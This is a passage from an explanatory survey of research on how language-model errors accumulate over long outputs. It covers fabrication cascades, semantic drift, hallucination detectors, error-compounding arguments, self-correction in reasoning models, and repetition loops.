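δ(x) = log p(x) − log s(x)

where p is the model's probability and s the stronger model's. A positive δ means that the model overrates the token by the stronger model's standard. Averaging over the model's own probabilities gives an exact split:

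average of δ² = (average of δ)² + variance of δ

Chakrabarti calls the first part bias and the second risk. The second part measures how much the disagreement varies across candidate tokens, so "spread" is a plainer name.

Suppose a model gives Warsaw and Kraków a probability of 0.5 each as Marie Curie's birthplace, while the stronger model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then δ is −0.59 for Warsaw and 1.61 for Kraków. The average is 0.51, which contributes 0.26 when squared, and the variance is 1.21, so most of the disagreement comes from the variance. The outcome depends heavily on which city the model samples, because one candidate is much worse than the other.

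As the Qwen3 models grew from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, spread rose from 31% to 49% of the total because bias shrank faster than spread did. At the start of a response's first fabrication, the model's uncertainty about the next token and its disagreement with the stronger model jumped. The uncertainty fell halfway back within one token, while the spread (as a standard deviation) took three to five.

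Chakrabarti argues that this lingering spread leads to the next fabrication while the model appears confident. Yet a disturbance that halves every few tokens is mostly gone after 15 or 20. In Qwen3-8B, the spread settled at 0.82, up from 0.75 before the fabrication, and in the smaller models it came even closer to its earlier level. The lingering spread could affect the next claim or two, but it is a poor explanation for a decline over hundreds of tokens.

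Chakrabarti also intervened on the spread. At points where the stronger model clearly preferred a token that the weaker one underrated, a program replaced the weaker model's probabilities for two tokens with

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the original average of δ, λ sets how strongly the program suppresses tokens whose δ is far from that average, and ν keeps the average unchanged. If the model gives a city a probability of 10% and the stronger model gives it 0.01%, the city's δ is 6.9, so it would lose most of its probability.

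With the best setting for each of six models, the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response fell by between 35% and 74%. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35% to 13%. The responses did not get shorter, and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so making fewer claims does not explain the drop.

Because the average of δ stays fixed, the intervention doesn't simply copy the stronger model's preferences. It still needs that model at every step to identify which tokens to suppress, and Chakrabarti presents the result as an upper limit on what such a method could achieve. Each Qwen3 and OLMo model had only about 20 responses, and choosing the best setting afterwards makes the reductions look larger than they would be on new prompts.

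The experiment also leaves the first fabrication in place. Help from a stronger model prevented later errors, but it might have worked equally well after a true claim. Chakrabarti tested the link between fabrications more directly by intervening only between two consecutive unsupported claims, which prevented the second one in 21% to 60% of cases. But those cases were chosen because the second claim was unsupported, so an intervention that merely made the model resample that claim would sometimes produce a supported one. In the earlier table, Qwen3-8B followed an unsupported claim with a supported one half the time, and the intervention prevented only 33% to 39% of its second fabrications. A random disturbance of similar size would have been a useful comparison.

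### Changing the first claim

The most direct test is to change an early claim and count the errors that follow. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They had it write biographies of 183 people, then put an error into the first sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943, and let the model continue.

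| Part of the biography | Accuracy with the original first sentence | Accuracy with the altered first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.1% | 83.0% |
| Second sentence | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.8% | 91.2% |

The planted error had almost no effect on later accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the correlation between errors in the unaltered biographies. It was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and not significant for facts further apart.

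This result is closer to Chakrabarti's than it first appears. In a series of right and wrong claims, the correlation between neighbouring claims is roughly the difference between the two rates in the earlier table, or 0.06 to 0.21. Zhao and colleagues also measured errors relative to each biography's average, which removes differences in difficulty between people. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) similarly found that an unfaithful sentence hardly helps predict whether the next sentence, or one a few sentences later, is unfaithful.

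However, a wrong birth date is an easy error to contain. Little in an actor's career depends on being a year younger, and GPT-4o can draw on many true facts about Harrison Ford. For an invented chemist, there are no true facts to draw on, and a birthplace affects her schools, her language and her first job. Zhao and colleagues' test is good evidence that an error doesn't make a model more error-prone in general, but it is weaker evidence about fabrications that later claims have to fit.

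### Why later claims are less accurate

Accuracy can fall during a response even if no error causes another. Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, studied this decline, which they call semantic drift, in 500 biographies by Llama 2 70B. They score each biography by finding the position k that best divides its correct facts from its incorrect ones:

drift score = maximum over k of ½ × (share correct before k + share incorrect after k)

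A score of 1 means that every correct fact comes before every incorrect one. The average was 0.78, about the same in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Picking the best position raises the score even for randomly ordered facts, so 0.78 is less extreme than it seems. Spataru and colleagues compared the scores with those of shuffled facts and found significant drift in more than 40% of the biographies.

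In 37% of them, the dividing point came within the first tenth of the facts. In one biography, the model correctly identified the subject as a rugby league player but made up the teams he had played for, evidently because it had learned little about him beyond his profession.

Newer models show a smaller decline. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o's accuracy was 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in ones of about 500. To test whether the length of the text caused the decline, they had the model write a section on someone's early life before a 200-word section on their career. Lengthening the first section from 100 to 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second by only 0.24 percentage points.

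Zhao and colleagues think the main cause is that the model runs out of facts it knows well. When it wrote 400 words on a person's early life and another 400 on their career, 86.0% of the facts were correct. When each 400-word text covered both topics, accuracy rose to 88.3%. Other pairs of topics gave similar differences. The texts were equally long, so errors had the same room to spread in both cases, and the result therefore fits the researchers' explanation better than snowballing. However, the researchers couldn't directly observe what the model knew.

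A model's accuracy can decline over the course of a long summary even when the whole source document is in its input. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source supported each part. For Llama-3.1-8B summarising documents of 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth to 0.61 in the last. Scores for human-written summaries of news stories dipped in the middle but recovered by the end.

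Mistral-7B had no consistent drop. Yang and colleagues found that Llama's attention to its own summary was higher when it wrote the last sentence than when it wrote earlier ones, while Mistral's stayed about the same. This could mean that Llama increasingly relied on its own text instead of the source, but a difference between two models can have many other causes.

### Whether larger models are less reliable

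Chakrabarti's abstract begins with the statement that bigger language models are less reliable. It rests on how much the share of unsupported claims rises during a response, relative to where it starts. These are the fitted values for Qwen3 on LongFact++:

| Model size | Unsupported at the start | Unsupported at the end | Relative rise | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 63.0% | 71.8% | 14% | 8.8 |
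| 1.7B | 38.3% | 56.9% | 49% | 18.6 |
| 4B | 26.5% | 49.4% | 87% | 22.9 |
| 8B | 21.2% | 41.7% | 97% | 20.5 |
| 14B | 18.7% | 34.1% | 82% | 15.4 |
| 32B | 11.1% | 28.1% | 153% | 17.0 |

The largest model has the steepest relative rise, but it is also the most accurate throughout. Even at the end of a response, it makes fewer unsupported claims than the 4-billion-parameter model does at nearly any point after the beginning. The rise in percentage points is largest at 4 billion parameters. The odds of an unsupported claim, which don't have the same ceiling as percentages, grow by a factor of 1.5 in the smallest model, 2.7 at 4 billion parameters and 3.1 at 32 billion. This factor increases with model size, but most of the increase occurs below 4 billion parameters.

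Chakrabarti's most striking figure, a 39-fold increase in degradation, comes from comparing two Qwen3 models on the FActScore biographies. The share of unsupported claims rose by 5.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and by 230% in the 32-billion-parameter one. But 90% of the smaller model's claims were unsupported at the start, so its share could not have risen by more than 11%.

On the other two benchmarks, the largest model does become less accurate as its answer goes on. Based on the fitted rates for WildHallucinations, its unsupported share is about 85% by the end, close to the smallest model's 92% and worse than the 14-billion-parameter model's 70%. It also ends up less accurate than the 14-billion-parameter model on the biographies. These results cover only 48 and 64 subjects, with wide margins of error, but they suggest that a large model's early accuracy is a poor predictor of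 its accuracy at the end of an answer on an obscure subject.

Running out of facts would explain why accuracy declines more in larger models. A model that has learned ten facts about a person can start with those and become less accurate afterwards, whereas a model that has learned none is wrong from the first sentence. Chakrabarti found a decline for subjects with and without a Wikipedia page, and it was significant in more models for subjects with one. This also fits the explanation, because a model is more likely to start accurately on a subject with a page.

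### Detectors that miss later fabrications

A program that looks for uncertainty may detect the start of a fabrication but miss the rest, since the remaining words of an invented name or title are easy to predict once a model has begun it. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) used answers in which people had marked each unsupported passage. In four older Llama and Mistral models, uncertainty about the next token identified the first token of a fabricated passage with an AUROC near 0.8, but was barely better than chance at identifying the tokens after it.

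*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) used the same collection of answers to measure how fabricated tokens cluster. After a fabricated token, the next one was also fabricated 90.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% after a faithful token. This difference mostly reflects the length of a false statement, about 11 tokens on average, rather than one false statement leading to another. Taking earlier tokens into account as well barely improved predictions of whether the next token would be fabricated.

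Itkin also tested how quickly detectors reacted when allowed one false alarm per 100 tokens. Each caught fewer than a third of the fabrications. The best needed 11 to 13 tokens to flag the ones they caught, by which time the false statement would usually be complete.

Chakrabarti examined whole claims with semantic entropy, which measures how much many sampled responses to the same prompt disagree in meaning. For each unsupported claim, a separate model judged whether each of 25 other responses supported it, contradicted it or did neither. Unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim scored 28% to 34% lower on average than those that began a run, and were nearly four times as numerous.

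The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the model had become more confident. The other 25 responses start again from the prompt, so they don't contain the first fabrication. If one response says Keller was born in Lisbon and published in a Lisbon journal, responses that place her in Vienna may never mention that journal. If none of the 25 mentions it, they all count as neither supporting nor contradicting the claim, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Chakrabarti also gives no scores for supported claims, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method still separates true claims from false ones.

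Nobody can calculate the spread from the weaker model's output alone, because it also depends on a stronger model's probabilities. Chakrabarti therefore describes the danger as invisible to the model itself. But hidden states contain more information than the output probabilities do, and Obeso and colleagues' probes found many invented names that uncertainty missed. Because these probes are designed to detect invented items, they can miss a false connection between two real ones, such as a claim that a real chemist worked at a university where she never did.

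### Stopping early and checking claims separately

If the correct facts tend to come first, a shorter answer should be more accurate. Spataru and colleagues tried several ways of stopping Llama 2 70B early:

| Method | Facts per biography | Correct | Correct facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 45% | All |
| Stop once ending the text is among the ten likeliest next tokens | 5 | 70% | 19% |
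| Stop when new samples agree less with the text | 13 | 68% | 46% |
| The same, choosing each sentence from five candidates | 17 | 67% | 54% |
| Stop at the best dividing point | 10 | 82% | 42% |

The last method needs the correct answers in advance, so it only shows what stopping early could achieve. It still loses more than half of the correct facts, because many come after the dividing point. Choosing each sentence for its agreement with other samples, without stopping early, raised accuracy to 53% and kept the biographies almost as long. This and the combined method required much more computation.

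Obeso and colleagues used their probe to stop a model as soon as it appeared to be inventing something and replace its answer with a version of "I don't know." On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those attempts right. Stopping it made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

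Checking claims separately can keep more of the text. The models Zhang and colleagues tested often rejected a false claim when they no longer had a wrong answer to support, so it is better to check claims in a new session than in the same conversation. This works only if the model knows enough to recognise the error. A model that cannot recall a rugby player's teams won't be able to correct them without an outside source. But when Spataru and colleagues let Llama 2 consult a question-answering system while it wrote, accuracy did not improve, partly because the model asked unnecessary questions and couldn't handle wrong answers.

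Checks also work better before other text builds on the claim. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) found that, in a chain of AI agents that pass text to one another, a check caught 75% of fabrications at the first handover, 52% at the second and 11% at the third. Dividing up a summarising task leaves the model less earlier text to build on. When Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B summarise a document in separate pieces and then merge them, the score for the last fifth rose from 0.64 to 0.75.

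## How errors accumulate, and when models recover

A language model cannot delete a token it has written, so a mistake stays in its input for the rest of the text. The effect on a long output depends largely on whether the model corrects the mistake later, though some researchers have concluded that long outputs must fail because mistakes persist. Models that reason in text before answering correct mistakes far more often than earlier models did, but they are better at correcting errors that experimenters insert than their own.

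### The (1 − e)ⁿ argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known case that errors must accumulate. Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, whatever came before it. A text of n tokens is then correct with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
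| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

LeCun argued that training can lower e, the chance of an error at each token, but cannot remove the problem, so solving it would require models that don't generate text one token at a time. According to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, he was still calling such models "doomed" in September 2025.

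Even under LeCun's assumptions, small improvements in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks possible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) points out that, by the same formula, if a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with success rate s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At a success rate of 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases that length from 69 steps to 693.

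### Where the assumptions fail

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) notes that the algebra is sound, so the dispute is about whether real errors are independent and permanent. An early commenter in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* replied that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer and then correct it.

A small change to the formula allows for this. Suppose a correct line of reasoning goes wrong with probability e at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. After n steps, it is correct with probability

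P = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With r = 0, this is LeCun's formula. With e = 1% and r = 10%, the probability levels off at 91%. Recovery helps when only the final answer matters, as in a maths problem. In a biography, a false sentence remains in the text even if the next one corrects it.

LeCun's e is also hard to measure. By definition, it includes only tokens that make a correct answer impossible, so it excludes mistakes that the model later corrects. Counting every visible mistake would therefore overestimate e.

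The formula also treats all tokens as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, separate k "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, from the rest:

P ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here a is the error rate of key tokens and b is the much lower rate of the others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If 90 tokens out of 1,000 are key, with a at 1% and b at 0.001%, the text is correct 40% of the time, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% error rate. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a text of 10,000 tokens is correct only about 0.01% of the time. Avoiding exponential decay requires the number of key tokens, k, to grow more slowly than the text. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not fitted their formula to data. Tokens that don't depend on distant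 context can also ruin an answer, such as a wrong digit in a short sum.

LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson's *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025). If errors cluster in some texts, more texts are error-free at the same average error rate. For example, if half of all texts have an error rate of 2% per token and the other half have none, the average is 1%, but 57% of 100-token texts are correct, compared with 37% if every text had a 1% rate.

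Clustering also makes data on long tasks hard to interpret. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compared AI agents' success rates on tasks with the time people needed for them. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant failure rate per minute of human work fitted the results well. At a constant rate, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, for example from 80% to 64%. Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis indicated that the failure rate falls as a task continues.

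The failure rate could fall because agents get steadier once they are past the start, or because tasks differ in difficulty. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would give the same curve even if the failure rate within each task never changed, because the hard tasks mostly fail early and leave the easier ones. Comparing success across tasks therefore cannot show whether errors accumulate within a task.

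### Training on true text and writing from one's own

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, in which the model always continues text from the training data, and generation, in which it continues its own output. A model trained only on correct text may never learn how to continue after a mistake. For years, many researchers believed that this mismatch made generated text steadily worse as it got longer.

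*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether exposure bias is serious in small models trained on Wikipedia. The models continued either real Wikipedia text or text they had written themselves. If exposure bias were serious, the continuations of real text should have been much better, and the gap should have grown with longer openings.

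The difference was about 1% on automatic measures and did not grow. On a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the quality of the continuations at an average of 3.61 after 60 words of real text and 3.59 after 60 of the model's own. Ratings of how well a continuation fitted its context differed by 3% to 4%, again with no clear growth.

When He and colleagues shuffled the words of the real opening, the model's continuations got worse, but the effect shrank as the model wrote more, which they call self-recovery.

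However, their measures mainly reward fluent wording. In one sample, the model continued its own text about an air force commander by saying he flew both jets and Japanese Zero fighters in the weeks after the war. A sentence like that can score well on fluency even if it is false. The openings were also no longer than about 100 words.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated text generation as imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's actions and can drift into situations the expert never faced. They found that errors accumulate and lower the quality of the text, and that perplexity does not capture this. Both studies used models far weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence of how serious the problem is now.

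### Mistakes in the history of a long task

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that tests execution without requiring planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. If the total is 12 and the next word is worth −5, the model should write 7.

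Each turn was scored against the total the model had written before it. If the model had wrongly written 20 and next had to subtract 5, then 15 would count as correct. One mistake therefore doesn't automatically make the later turns wrong, as it would if they were checked only against the true total.

Without written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven open models in this test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Models were nearly perfect at looking up values and adding pairs of numbers when they did each separately, so the difficulty came from doing both while keeping track of the total. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could maintain a simpler counter, which only goes up by one, where they failed to maintain this running total.

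Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers contained no errors, any decline must come from the length of the text, and very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 showed almost no decline. But in every model without a reasoning mode, including the larger ones, accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. This effect is called self-conditioning. Because the experimenters changed only the earlier answers, the results are evidence that the errors caused the further drop.

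Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors act like examples in a prompt. If the history is full of wrong totals, a good predictor of text will continue the pattern. The planted errors in the experiment are much denser than most real ones, so it is better evidence that the effect exists than of how much damage the effect does in ordinary use.

Telling the model to check its previous total before continuing gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the space available for text and contained errors of their own. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input worked better, but this is possible only when the older turns no longer matter.

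The accuracy of Qwen3 models in reasoning mode stayed about the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Ordinary models prompted to think step by step still got worse, so training seems to matter as well as the written steps. Sinha and colleagues read the Qwen3 models' private reasoning and found that it did not refer back to earlier answers. The models may therefore have stayed accurate by ignoring the wrong totals rather than correcting them.

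Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, no model managed more than six steps at 80% accuracy, while GPT-5, released in 2025, managed 2,176 with reasoning. If errors were independent and permanent, that result would require GPT-5 to fail on no more than about one step in 10,000.

Less artificial tasks show a similar tendency. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed attempts by AI agents and roughly estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, such as an agent repeating the same useless search. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open models answered hard multiple-choice questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they gave repeated one they had seen. If the conversation already contained several of the wrong options, many of these matches could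 be due to chance.

### Errors that models correct only in a user's message

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't, or because nothing prompts it to. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user asks for 1 + 1 and the model's answer already begins with "The answer is 3." In the other, the user's message contains the wrong answer. The self-correction blind spot is

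1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own answer) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the proportional drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. A drop from 80% to 20%, for example, is a blind spot of 75%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tests ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics.

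Adding the single word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Several models then did about as well as their reasoning versions:

| Model | Correct after an error in its own answer | The same, with "Wait" added | Its reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

The models could therefore correct many of these errors, but they usually didn't start correcting them. Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states of two smaller models that distinguishes errors in the user's message from errors in the model's own output. Steering the hidden states towards the user-error side made the models correct themselves more often. "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states along this direction, so it must work differently.

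The two versions differ both in whose error it is and in where the model is in the conversation. When the error is in the model's own answer, the model is partway through a message that may look finished, whereas an error in a user's message calls for a new reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of these two differences.

The effect is also much smaller for natural errors. When Tsui presented mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected as if they were the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not have known enough to correct some of the rest. GPT-4 did much better in the snowballing experiments, but there the questions were directly about the false claim.

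Prompting a model with "Wait" is safe only when the model has made an error. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, cite earlier work in which models asked to review their answers often changed correct ones to wrong ones.

### How reasoning models learn to go back

People rarely publish their false starts, so the text that models learn from contains few of them. In five common collections of example answers for training chat models, Tsui found that the typical answer contained no words like "Wait" or "Hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Those answers are also longer, which explains some of the difference. But fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short examples from one of these two collections reduced its blind spot by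 76%.

Reinforcement learning can produce text in which a model corrects its own mistakes, without human examples. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a response that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and more than one that continues with the mistake and reaches a wrong answer. Training then makes the whole sequence more likely, including the "Wait" that introduces the correction. As with other skills, this works only if the model already corrects itself occasionally.

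Von Recum and colleagues measured how well nine open reasoning models recover from disruptions. They took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, cut it off at one of five points and added text such as a wrong step, a false mathematical fact or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The model then wrote eight continuations, and it passed if most of them reached the right answer.

Nearly all the models passed almost every time. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five successive wrong steps with reasoning between them. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Early disruptions did more harm than late ones. For eight of the nine models, a wrong step made the reasoning 9% to 32% longer on average.

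Reasoning models expressed doubt more often right after a disruption, then returned to their normal rate within about five sentences. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far, the content stayed the same but much of the doubt disappeared. The reasoning models continued in this more confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including planted errors. This suggests that doubt helps models recover, although paraphrasing may have removed other useful features.

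A model can reach a correct final answer without correcting an earlier error. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes models that explicitly correct a planted error from those that carry on as if it weren't there. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes cases where the written reasoning is corrupted but the final answer is right.

Every problem in von Recum's tests was one that all nine models had already solved, and another model had written the errors. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, looked at errors that arose naturally in open models, mostly with 3 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o marked flaws in their reasoning, and the researchers counted how often a flawed response still reached the right answer:

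| Test | Reasoning models | Ordinary chat models |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 40.8% | 17.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| LogiQA2 (logical arguments) | 11.1% | 24.5% |

These rates are far below those for planted errors. They may even be too high, because one of the flaws GPT-4o marked was a "lucky guess", which by definition ends in a correct answer. On the other hand, many of the flawed responses were to problems the models could not have solved anyway, which lowers the rates. For a capable model on a problem it can solve, the true rate probably lies between those in the two studies.

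### Noticing a mistake and fixing it

A model can backtrack and still get the answer wrong. In *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), nearly all reasoning on a hard maths competition contained some backtracking, whether or not the answer was right. Correct attempts usually backtracked earlier, while wrong ones kept revising until late. Nyandwi and colleagues found that once something had gone wrong, self-correction was strongly associated with success, but expressing uncertainty was not.

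A model's hidden states may contain signs of an error that don't appear in its text. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished correct from incorrect reasoning with an AUROC of 0.95. The models' stated confidence in wrong reasoning was 4.55 out of 5, almost as high as for correct reasoning. The probe's AUROC was 0.79 after only one step. Like the earlier probes for correctness, it may mostly have detected how hard the question was. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to fix the errors.

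Models often fail to solve a problem even when told where the mistake is. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) tested four older chat models, which solved fewer than 40% of the problems with this help. The paper nonetheless concluded that the models fail mainly because they don't notice mistakes as they reason.

Models also differ in whether they backtrack when they can. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles in which they could undo moves. Weaker models did so constantly and sometimes reached solutions they would otherwise have missed. Stronger models rarely did, and the two strongest were less accurate when they had the option. On practical software tasks, however, where agents get feedback such as error messages, METR found that newer agents were much better at adapting to mistakes than GPT-4, which tended to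 repeat failed actions.

Recovery seems to depend more on the ability of the model that continues the text than on which model made the mistake. When von Recum and colleagues gave the smallest model's disrupted reasoning to QwQ-32B, it succeeded on 97% of the problems. The smallest model succeeded on only 67% when it continued QwQ-32B's disrupted reasoning. Each problem contained everything needed to solve it, so a capable model could work out the answer again and find the contradiction. Mara Keller's invented birthplace creates no such contradiction, so a model could find the mistake only by checking whether she exists.

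## Repeating content and avoiding it

Words already in a text can make a language model more or less likely to write them again. Some attention heads copy earlier words, while others lower the probability of copying. When copying dominates, a model may repeat the same sentence until it reaches its length limit. This is now rare in ordinary chat answers, but small reasoning models still do it often when they always output the most probable token. An instruction not to use a word also puts that word in the context, but models usually follow such instructions. They fail most often when the banned word is the obvious one to write.

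### How a model copies earlier text

Much of the copying comes from induction heads. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. According to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), this takes two heads working together. Suppose a biography has already mentioned Mara Keller, the invented chemist from the earlier examples, and has just reached "Mara" again:

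1. One head has copied information about each token into the position after it, so the hidden state at the first "Keller" records that "Mara" came before.
2. At the second "Mara", the induction head searches for a position with that record, attends to "Keller" and makes it more likely as the next token.

The model needs no stored information about Keller. The pattern works even for pairs of tokens that never occurred in training, so it can keep an invented name consistent throughout a text. It operates alongside the mechanisms that retrieve facts about a character.

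Some attention heads seem to copy whole words or ideas. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) compares these "concept" heads with ordinary induction heads in Llama-2-7B. When the model is about to copy a word that it splits into several tokens, such as "windowpane" (three tokens), the ordinary heads attend to the next token they will copy, while the concept heads attend to the word's last token, where the hidden state can represent the whole word. This kind of copying could carry an idea forward without its exact wording.

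### Why one repeat makes the next more likely

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repetition reinforces itself. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles, gave it texts that each repeated one sentence 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token in each repeat. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love oranges. I love" with its probability after "I love" alone. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 random strings of tokens.

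A single earlier copy of a sentence raised the probability of more than 90% of its tokens. The average probability rose almost steadily with further copies, then levelled off. It rose faster and reached higher levels for sentences that were already likely than for random strings.

Self-reinforcement helps explain why loops appear mainly when a program always picks the most probable token. Such a program writes likely sentences, which reinforce themselves most, and it needs less reinforcement to repeat them than a program that samples. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and each has a 0.6 probability of matching the earlier copy if the tokens before it matched. A program that always picks the top token will repeat the sentence every time, whereas one that samples will repeat it only 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, of the time. If several repeats have raised the probability to 0.99, sampling also repeats the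 sentence 90% of the time. Sampling therefore helps much more before a loop starts than during one.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" again and again. Only 0.02% of the sentences in its Wikipedia training text repeated the one before. But names and set phrases do recur in human writing, and copying them is usually a good prediction. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to copy as a shortcut and applies it too widely.

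*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) found the effect in models of every size tested, not just small ones. Repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.

Researchers knew about the loops before they measured the feedback. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) credits Holtzman and colleagues with drawing wide attention to "neural text degeneration" in 2020. They showed that searching for the most probable text can produce generic, repetitive writing. They proposed nucleus sampling, which draws each token from the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 90%. This keeps some randomness but excludes very unlikely tokens.

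Repetition loops became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved. *LZ Penalty* (2025) reports that the leading chat models largely no longer needed special measures against repetition, even when the most likely token is always chosen. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared 13 models on four topics and found loops in close to 0% of most models' answers, but Mistral had them in about 12% to 14% of its answers on health misinformation.

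### What happens inside a model during a loop

The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research on "repetition neurons". Those in the middle layers tend to detect a repeating pattern, and those near the top push the model to continue it. Many repetition neurons amplify signals from induction heads. A loop may develop when induction heads contribute so much to the output scores that other heads have little influence.

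Steering experiments also provide causal evidence. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) identified "repetition features" in GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, mostly in the middle and final layers. Activating these features increased repetition, but activating other features by the same amount did not. These results don't show that the features start loops in ordinary text.

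Loops may have different causes. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) compared repetition that follows natural text with repetition that the prompt sets up as a pattern to continue. The two kinds involved different mechanisms, and the models could produce the same repeated text with different levels of confidence. Xu and colleagues wrote the repeats into the input, so their measurements may describe how a loop continues better than how it starts.

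Removing the mechanism behind repetition doesn't always solve the underlying problem, which may be that the model lacks the information it needs. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports that editing neurons reduced exact repetition. But on difficult factual questions, models with 26 and 31 billion parameters often kept correcting themselves until they ran out of space. One generated thousands of tokens in search of a television episode title it hadn't learned, at one point writing "no...I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly".

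### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models are more prone to loops because their training includes many examples of going back over earlier steps. Pipis and colleagues tested open models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

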